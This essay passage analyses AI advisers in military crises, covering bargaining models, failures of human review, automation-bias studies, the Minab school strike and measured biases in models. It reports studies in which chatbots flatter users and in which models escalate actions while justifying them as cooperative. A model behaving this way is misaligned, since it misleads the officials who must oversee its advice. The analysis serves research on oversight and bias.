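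The fall from 17% to 2% is probably too optimistic. Fearon traced such disagreements largely to private information about forces and resolve, which each government has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Two copies of one model would still get different secret files. If half the variance in each estimate came from those files and half from a model's judgment, a correlation of 0.8 in judgment would give an overall correlation of 0.4, and the chance that no settlement exists would be about 11%.

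Shared errors about the cost of war do not cancel out in this way. If both sides' models expected fighting to cost half as much as it really would, the range of acceptable settlements would shrink to 0.1. Even if their estimates of who would win had a correlation of 0.8, no settlement would be acceptable to both sides about 15% of the time, nearly as often as if their errors were independent and they estimated the costs correctly.

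Similar models can reduce mutual optimism, but they also remove an independent check on the facts. The benefit is largest in a dispute over territory or concessions, where the two sides have time to bargain and disagree mainly about the balance of forces. The lost check matters more in a crisis that begins with a sudden and ambiguous event.

### Fey and Ramsay's objection

The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay doubt that mutual optimism causes wars between rational states. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), they argue that a rival's willingness to fight is information. Suppose each side's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each side knows only its own army's strength. Equal armies have even chances, and a strong army beats a weak one 80% of the time. A side with a strong army puts its chance of winning at 65%, the average of 50% and 80%. If both are strong,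 they disagree by 30 percentage points, more than the 20 points they would jointly lose by fighting, and war seems unavoidable.

But if only a strong side would choose to fight, then each can tell from the other's willingness to fight that the other's army is strong. Both should revise their estimated chances of winning to 50%. They then no longer disagree, and both prefer to settle. Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result for states that start from the same beliefs, reason correctly from what they learn, and can each avoid war by accepting a known settlement.

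Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that the argument depends mostly on the last condition. A government in a crisis usually can't avoid war by settling on fixed terms, because its rival decides what to demand. They found that mutual optimism can lead to war between fully rational states in a standard bargaining model, where one side makes an offer without knowing how strong the other is.

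The condition that states reason correctly is also doubtful for AI delegates. A delegate would have to lower its estimate of its own side's chances when the rival showed that it was ready to fight. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same military facts with and without news of the rival's readiness. The inference would be easier if both governments knew that they used the same model, since the rival's confidence could then come only from something in the rival's own files, but governments keep such details secret. If Fey and Ramsay are right about states that reason well, similar models would give those states little protection against mutual optimism, because they hardly needed it, and the states would still lose an independent check.

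## How an error passes human review

An AI delegate's mistake does no harm if someone catches it before the government acts on it. States that promise human control of nuclear decisions are relying on this kind of review, and Petrov's judgment in 1983 shows that it can work. But reviewers need time to look at the evidence and some reason to doubt the machine, and they may have neither in a crisis.

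Suppose a model wrongly concludes from satellite photographs that a rival is loading missiles onto a ferry. The table shows how that claim could pass from the model's answer into a military order.

| Stage | Who could stop the error | Why it may pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a question | The analyst who asked | The answer reads well, and the photographs are not on the screen |
| The analyst files a report | A supervisor | Checked and unchecked claims look the same in the standard format |
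| Other offices use the report | Their own analysts | They treat it as a colleague's finding and may not know that a model wrote it |
| A minister chooses a response | Advisers and lawyers | Every option assumes that the report is right, and the deadline is close |
| Forces carry out the order | The crews, or an official who recalls them | Crews see little of the evidence, and nobody can recall a missile |

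The false report about a Chinese ship got through every stage until aircraft were in the air. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford. Schneider says there have always been bad officers who never asked where their data came from, but AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see the source.

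### Why a more accurate system can let more errors through

If a share *e* of reports are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then the share of all reports that are wrong and still get through is

$$e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose people make errors in 10% of reports and review catches 90% of those errors. Then 1% of reports still contain an error after review. If an AI system errs in only 5% of reports but review catches only 70% of its errors, 1.5% of reports still contain an error. Reviewers would have to catch 80% of the AI system's errors to match the human result. A system that erred in 1% of reports would match it without any review.

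There are good reasons to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors from AI than from people. With human colleagues, a supervisor knows who tends to exaggerate and can ask them how sure they are. Reviewers may also relax when they seldom find a mistake. A 2016 research survey by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people accepted more wrong advice from consistently highly accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, although the total number of errors may still fall.

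A higher volume of reports also lets more errors through. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each report can check 48 in an eight-hour day. At the human rates above, about one wrong report gets through every two days. If an AI system produces 480 reports a day, the same reviewer can check only a tenth of them. Even if the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong reports in that tenth, about 22 wrong reports get through each day.

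### Experiments on trust in machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a simple military task, deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

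Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The figure for the most experienced group is probably the least certain, since only 25 people answered both questions in a short AI quiz correctly. Participants followed AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when they read that the system had been tested extensively.

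Changing an answer after receiving advice is not always a mistake, however. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart lose nothing by taking advice. The experiment therefore shows fairly well which people follow a machine's advice, but it is weaker evidence of overreliance.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The researchers estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8% of the rounds with wrong AI advice, compared with 18% for the earlier participants, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background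 and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were all American and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

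The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of them, or about 519 rounds, which is close to the 516 rounds the paper's percentage is based on.

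In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Analysts usually see the machine's output first, which may matter a great deal. In 2023 a team led by Thomas Dratsch asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with an AI system's suggestion in view. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. Radiologists are not intelligence officers, but they were trained professionals doing their usual work, so the cadets' resistance to bad advice may not carry over to analysts who see the machine's output first.

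People can also make a fatal error by distrusting a system that is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a descending fighter. Kahn and colleagues write, less exactly, that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this. On either account, the system's data was more accurate than the crew's reports.

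Sometimes an organisation decides how much its staff should trust a machine. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members that was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped much.

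### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system followed fixed rules and had not learned from data, but its crews, like people reviewing an AI system's output, had to decide whether to trust it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British accident report found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

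Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Ten days later, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer saw what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile and told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, shooting down an American F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

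In the Tornado case, people reviewed the machine's error and approved it. In the F/A-18 case, they thought the decision was still theirs, but the software had already been set to make it. Horowitz and Kahn blame both machine and human failures, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the attack the war's deadliest reported strike. By late September the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, but Admiral Cooper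 had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*).

The school building once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to satellite images, a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. American records still listed it as a military site. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, and commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

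Other checks could have caught the mistake. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings that old intelligence needed to be verified again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

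Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict:

- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people.
- Just Security reports that a preliminary inquiry traced the mistake to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, while investigators were still looking at whether an AI-assisted system had contributed.
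- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. They listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, goes further than the article under it.

Three published accounts do not show whether an AI system put the school on the target list, ranked it or only passed on an existing entry. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not create targets directly but helps to find points of interest for intelligence officers.

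The Pentagon's findings might settle this. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document was nearly finished but would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

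The more plausible case against AI concerns speed. Semafor reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. If a careful check of one target takes two hours, checking the first day's 1,000 targets within 24 hours would require about 83 people working around the clock. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. But planners may have prepared many of the targets well before the war, so the pace of the first day does not show how long anyone had to check the school.

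An outdated record can cause such a strike without AI. In May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had identified the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer had doubts and called colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The error at Minab was much the same, and if AI contributed, it most likely did so by leaving people less time to find the error.

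The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system after Minab. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets. Such a check might well have flagged the school, since there was public information about it. But Maven still cannot correct the official database on its own, so a person has to act on its warning, and nobody acted on the analyst's note in 2019.

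There is little evidence that AI makes targeting safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after AI was introduced. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise, but Shabibi found no sign that AI had reduced the harm.

### Generated scenarios and hostile intent

In a crisis, officials also have to review forecasts, which they can't check against a photograph. James Johnson argued in 2026 that generative AI makes hostile interpretations of a rival's behaviour seem certain. In his account, a model that keeps generating unlikely paths to war makes them feel normal to planners. It then attaches a precise probability and a vivid simulation to ambiguous behaviour, such as an exercise or a convoy, so officials treat one possible interpretation as a finding. When they raise their alert level in response,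 he argues, the rival reacts, and its reaction seems to confirm the forecast.

Johnson illustrates this with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. One officer suggests that China may only be making a show of force, but the admiral doesn't want to be responsible for another Pearl Harbor. US forces disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system then raises its estimate to 95%.

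The last step, from 82% to 95%, is a mistake in reasoning that a reviewer could catch. It is correct only if China is about four times as likely to mobilise when it plans to attack as when it does not. But China might well mobilise in response to the American alert, whatever its plans. If there is a 90% chance of that, mobilisation can raise the estimate only to about 83.5%. To avoid this mistake, an AI delegate needs information about what its own government has just done and has to include it in the calculation.

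Johnson's scenarios, which he wrote with help from language models, are illustrations, not evidence. A model can produce hundreds of such detailed stories, and some older evidence suggests that detail makes a forecast more persuasive. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a possible break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those who read that the break would follow a Soviet invasion of Poland rated it more likely than those who read only about the break, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more probable than a break alone.

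Johnson also thinks a model could miss a signal of restraint. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and human analysts understood this. Johnson suggests an AI system might have labelled the attack as simple aggression. That is possible, but a current language model might well notice the restraint if it knew there were no casualties, though nobody seems to have tested this.

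In a 2024 exercise about Taiwan at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, leaders instead delayed their decisions because they stopped to question the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Johnson, who cites the exercise, worries that such caution could raise tensions when commanders need to act quickly. In many crises, though, a delay gives both sides time to check the facts and talk. The exercise provides little evidence about leaders who have used an AI adviser for years and have seldom seen it fail.

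Johnson (2026) argues in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will trust, question or override a machine differently from leaders who stick to a doctrine. If this is right, a review process that worked under one president may not work under the next.

### Checks with evidence behind them

The best-supported check is to make reviewers examine the evidence for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the machine are a less reliable check because, if they are too simple or too demanding, they can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

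One way to encourage independent judgment is to have analysts record their own assessment before they see the machine's. The contrast between the cadets and the radiologists is consistent with this, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. This step takes time, so armed forces would lose some of the speed they buy AI for.

Training probably helps, though the West Point study can't separate its effect from that of selection. The cadets also changed their answer more often when they read that an adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they read that it had been tested less (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgment, and in a real office it would be if the label were accurate. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the less tested one.

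A second reviewer can help a lot. If 5% of an AI system's reports are wrong and one reviewer catches 70% of the errors, 1.5% of all reports are wrong and still pass review. Adding a second, equally accurate reviewer cuts this to 0.45% if the two miss errors independently, but only to about 1% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The second reviewer should therefore work from different sources.

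Governments can also measure how well their reviewers catch errors. Airports already test X-ray operators by projecting fake weapons onto their screens. An intelligence service could plant 100 known errors among its AI-written reports. If reviewers caught 70, the true catch rate would probably be between 61% and 79%. Planted errors would also remind reviewers that the system can be wrong, but someone would have to remove them all before the reports went any further.

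Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose rules for American decision-support systems, including a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and logs of the system's reasoning. They also warn that officers who keep deferring to a machine may lose the skill to judge without it. Their proposals are sensible, but they give no evidence in the memo of how many errors these rules would catch. Careful review of every target would also limit how many targets a force could strike in a day, which commanders may resist.

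### When the delegate acts first

A person cannot review a machine's action beforehand if the machine acts faster than the person can check it. In January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator had lost contact with headquarters and had ten seconds to decide.

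With so little time for review, the earlier comparison between people and AI reverses in favour of AI. If nobody can review either one, a person who errs in 10% of cases makes twice as many mistakes as a system that errs in 5%. This is the strongest argument for automatic defence against missiles and cyberattacks. But none of the system's errors are then caught before they affect the rival state. Giving a person the power to stop the system doesn't help if checking takes five minutes and the system fires after one.

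Reviewing an action afterwards helps only if people can still undo it or explain it in time. A government could therefore let a delegate act first when the action is easy to reverse, such as moving a ship away from a confrontation, and require approval for anything that might kill. But even a reversible action can do damage before anyone reverses it. In Johnson's Taiwan scenario, Chinese commanders took the dispersal of US aircraft as a sign of attack, although the United States could have called the aircraft back at any time.

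## Do the new errors outweigh the human biases removed?

A government that keeps AI out of its crisis decisions still depends on people, who have started wars by mistake. To be useful, an AI delegate therefore only has to make fewer or less harmful errors than the leaders and advisers whose judgment it replaces. Psychologists have measured the human errors fairly well, but it is harder to say how many of them a model removes, because models learn from text that people wrote and can pick up the same biases.

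### How human biases push a crisis towards war

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information into what they already believe about a rival and tend to see the rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Some of President Kennedy's advisers took this as a deliberate escalation by Moscow, but Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Khrushchev's approval.

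Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon listed biases that psychologists had documented over 40 years, and concluded in 2007 that all of them favoured hawks, the advisers who prefer force to concessions. One is loss aversion. Given a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90% chance of losing $1,000, most people take the gamble, although its average loss is $900. A leader who is losing a war may fight on for the same reason. Another is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because the other side made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews liked an Israeli peace plan less when researchers told them it came from the Palestinians.

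Their list does not show how strong these biases are among officials. The best data on overconfidence are the 63,130 probability judgments that Friedman (2025) collected from 1,894 military and civilian officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. If they had made every judgment with less certainty, 96% of them would have scored better. They were also prone to false positives, which Friedman suggests may contribute to both exaggerated threats and mutual optimism.

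These were quick survey answers, so finished intelligence assessments may be better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) describes simulated war games in which players who overrated their chances were more likely to attack. McDermott also describes the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take, and gives the example of Vladimir Putin expecting to win in Ukraine within three days. Leaders can also shut out the people who might correct them. In 1980 President Carter held the decisive meetings on a hostage rescue in Iran while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, was away, because Vance opposed the mission.

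The European Leadership Network, a think tank, asked analysts, former military advisers and technologists to work through a simulated nuclear crisis. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) report seven biases that participants considered important. One is the assumption of bad faith. Many participants assumed before the simulation began that any conciliatory signal would be a trick. The workshop gathered reflections but no measurements, so it is better evidence of what worries specialists than of how often these biases determine the outcome of a crisis.

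### When emotion and doubt held leaders back

Fear generally makes people see more risk and act more cautiously, while anger does the opposite. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026) asked people to imagine a major military escalation against the United States. In their military sample, 89% said they would feel a high level of anger and 29% a high level of fear. If real leaders react similarly, using a system without emotions would remove more recklessness than caution. But people are poor at predicting their feelings, and few respondents could have known what responsibility for a nuclear war feels like.

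Kennedy's restraint on 27 October 1962 supports the other side. He and his advisers had earlier agreed to bomb a missile site in Cuba if it shot down an American plane. When one did, he held off, worried about what would follow. By some Soviet accounts, a submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo the same day, after American ships had dropped small depth charges around his submarine, but another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

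In November 1983, some Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. A secret review for the president later concluded that the officers involved had been right but had acted on instinct rather than good information.

Only some of this restraint came from fear. Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite alarm for reasons that a model could also have used. Perroots had less evidence, and it is harder to say what a model would have needed to know to give the same advice.

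These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember restraint that prevented a disaster. Fear can make a leader hold back or strike first, depending on whether attacking or waiting seems more dangerous. In 1914, German generals argued for an early war partly because they feared Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

### Which biases do models inherit?

Models do not get tired or angry, but they can still reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training text. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne, who later ran the nuclear tournament, tested whether five models take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose between a safe, a moderate and a risky option, all with the same average result.

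| Scenario | Option | Chosen when facing a loss | Chosen when facing a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | Moderate | 75% | 45% |
| Border dispute | Moderate | 75% | 33% |
| Trade route | Moderate | 12% | 18% |
| Career change | Safe | 87% | 42% |
| Championship game | Risky | 86% | 1% |

In the two military confrontations, the models followed the human pattern, though they almost never chose the riskiest option. In the career scenario, they showed the opposite pattern. When Payne replaced the stories with plain mathematics, the human pattern disappeared, which suggests that models pick it up from the language of particular situations.

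According to the paper's abstract, military scenarios produced much larger effects than civilian ones, but the championship game produced the largest effect. The game was tied in one version, while in the loss version the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left. A sensible coach would gamble then, so part of the effect was reasonable. The same may be true of the military scenarios if their loss versions also described a worse position.

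Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven more recent models on six biases and got very different results. Each of 30 management decisions came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a number mentioned in passing. If a model's average choice on a scale of *n* options was *μ*<sub>C</sub> in the neutral version and *μ*<sub>T</sub> in the other, its bias score was

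$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

where *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, clearly followed the human pattern. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to persist with a failing plan all leaned the opposite way in all seven models. With only five decisions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing.

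A reversed bias is still an error, because the model has reacted to something that should not matter. It is also a new error, so a government that expected a rival's AI delegate to take more risks when threatened with losses, as a human leader might, could find that it takes fewer.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. But the models seldom reasoned for more than a few thousand tokens, and none was a leading model of late 2026, so this may not hold for systems that work on a problem for hours. Anchoring fell in all five anchoring decisions when Kraishan tried a simpler remedy, telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering, though five cases are too few to be sure it works. An intelligence service could try the same instruction on a model that has just read an outdated count of enemy missiles.

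The reversed framing effect also conflicts with earlier studies. *CogBias* (2026) cites two from 2024 in which models showed framing effects like those of people, sometimes stronger after training to follow instructions. McDermott's claim that AI "simply replicates human errors at scale" is too simple, because models copy some biases, reverse others, and may do either depending on the subject.

A model can also pick up a bias from the material it reads during a task. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 read summaries of research on loss aversion, then accept or reject a series of bets. One summary put the weight of a loss at 1.96 times that of an equal gain, another at 1.31 and a third at 1.07. The models' choices were more loss-averse when the summary reported stronger loss aversion in humans, even though the research described loss aversion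 as a bias.

The models had instructions to answer using only the information provided, which may explain some of this copying. But an analyst could easily give a similar instruction along with a file describing how past leaders had refused to accept losses, and the model might then recommend refusing them too. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing a description of behaviour from advice to follow it.

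### Overconfidence

Models are also overconfident, to a degree that depends on the task. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had calibration errors of only 2 to 3 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. When models judged whether future scientific advances were feasible, every model's error was between 16 and 31 points.

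The second task is closer to a crisis forecast because it concerns events that have not happened yet. When the officials in Friedman's surveys gave a 90% probability, they were 32 points too confident. That figure covers one level of confidence and the models' figures cover all levels, so the two groups can't be ranked, but neither group's stated confidence should be taken at face value.

Both AI models and officials can improve with training. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 forecasting questions cut an open Qwen model's calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 points. Friedman found that two minutes of instruction significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. It is therefore unfair to compare a carefully trained model with officials who have never had feedback on their judgments, as seems to be normal in national security.

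### Whether models flatter the people they advise

A sycophantic model, one that tells leaders what they want to hear, would strengthen their biases. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the effects of sycophancy on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making a final choice, while others decided without one.

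The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But it also made people's choices less extreme, bringing the two camps closer by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a right answer, accuracy rose slightly. This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentioned facts and objections that the user had overlooked. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, most of the moderating effect disappeared, but the chatbot still did not push people further toward their initial leaning. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% had expected AI advice to make choices more extreme.

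A comparison with 54 other models showed no clear trend towards more flattery over time. That is reassuring, but unlike these participants, a president in a crisis already has expert advisers, so a chatbot has fewer overlooked facts to add. The president may also have held a view of the rival for years. Attendees at the European Leadership Network's workshop thought officials would trust AI when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it did not. Pogrebna and Paul did not measure this, and the experiment with 1,500 people found little sign of it.

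The comparison also depends on whom the chatbot replaces. A dictator whose advisers are afraid to disagree might hear more objections from a mildly sycophantic chatbot than from them, but a president who replaced a secretary of state like Vance with the same chatbot would hear fewer.

### People and models in the same crisis

Few studies have put people and models into the same crisis. The best known is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. The researchers organised 214 national-security specialists into 48 teams that advised an American president in a game about a confrontation near Taiwan, and they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams. Halfway through, a new American AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the teams had to plan a response.

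The teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the specialists did, but this was true of only 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models behaved less like the specialists. Payne summarises the study as finding models significantly more aggressive than the specialists, whereas Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be. The milder version is closer to the results. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to let the AI weapon pick targets more often than the specialists did, but all three models also more often told crews to hold fire unless fired on.

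The models were particularly bad at representing differences between people. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The simulated advisers hardly argued, and the researchers call their discussions a "farcical harmony". A government that used such a model to predict a rival cabinet's decisions could miss a split between the cabinet's hawks and moderates.

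In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with graduate students in four simulations run at American universities. Three covered geopolitical disputes over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the other covered a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round. In the second round this fell to between 16% and 33%, which is hardly better than chance. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17% and 33% of the time.

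This does not mean that the models chose badly, since the students' choices were not right answers. It is more worrying that all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round while explaining them mainly in terms of stability and cooperation. An official who read only the explanations might not notice the escalation. The students' choices also became more severe, but stayed near the middle of the range.

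Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because events eventually show who was right. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single round in 2024, and that comparing them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on another leaderboard.

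According to Friedman, national-security officials were more overconfident than the ordinary participants in the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. Even a model that forecasts slightly less well than the best of those participants could therefore give a government much better probabilities for crisis decisions than it usually gets. But most forecasting questions have many precedents and nobody trying to mislead the forecaster, unlike questions about a rival's next move in a nuclear crisis.

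### Adding human bias to Fearon's model

Fearon's bargaining model can show how much noise a government should accept in return for less bias. In the earlier example, the chance of no settlement was 17%, given a joint cost of war of 0.2 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. Adding the human tendency to favour one's own side raises that chance.

Suppose that each side overrates its own chances by *b* on average. The biases push the two estimates apart by 2*b*, so with a joint cost *c*, a spread *σ* and an error correlation *r*, the chance of no settlement becomes

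$$P = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-2b}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

If each side overrates its chances by five percentage points, the chance of no settlement rises from 17% to 32%. An unbiased AI adviser on each side would bring it back to 17% if the advisers' estimates were no noisier than the leaders' own. If the advisers' estimates had twice the spread of the leaders', the whole benefit would disappear.

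| Who makes the estimates | Bias on each side | Spread | Error correlation | Chance of no settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who favour their own side | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 32% |
| Unbiased models with the same spread | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 17% |
| Unbiased models with twice the spread | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 32% |
| Models that keep half the human bias | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0 | 24% |
| Unbiased, noisier and partly similar models | 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 25% |
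| Very similar models that favour their users | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 15% |

In the last row, the bias undoes most of the benefit of using similar models. Without the bias, such models would leave only a 2% chance of no settlement. A sycophantic model is dangerous here because two copies can share every belief about tanks and missiles and still each favour the government they serve.

Researchers could test whether a model overestimates the chances of the side it advises by giving it the same military facts twice, once as each side's adviser, and asking for that side's chance of winning. The two answers should add up to 100%. If they were 58% and 52%, the estimates would be too high by an average of five percentage points.

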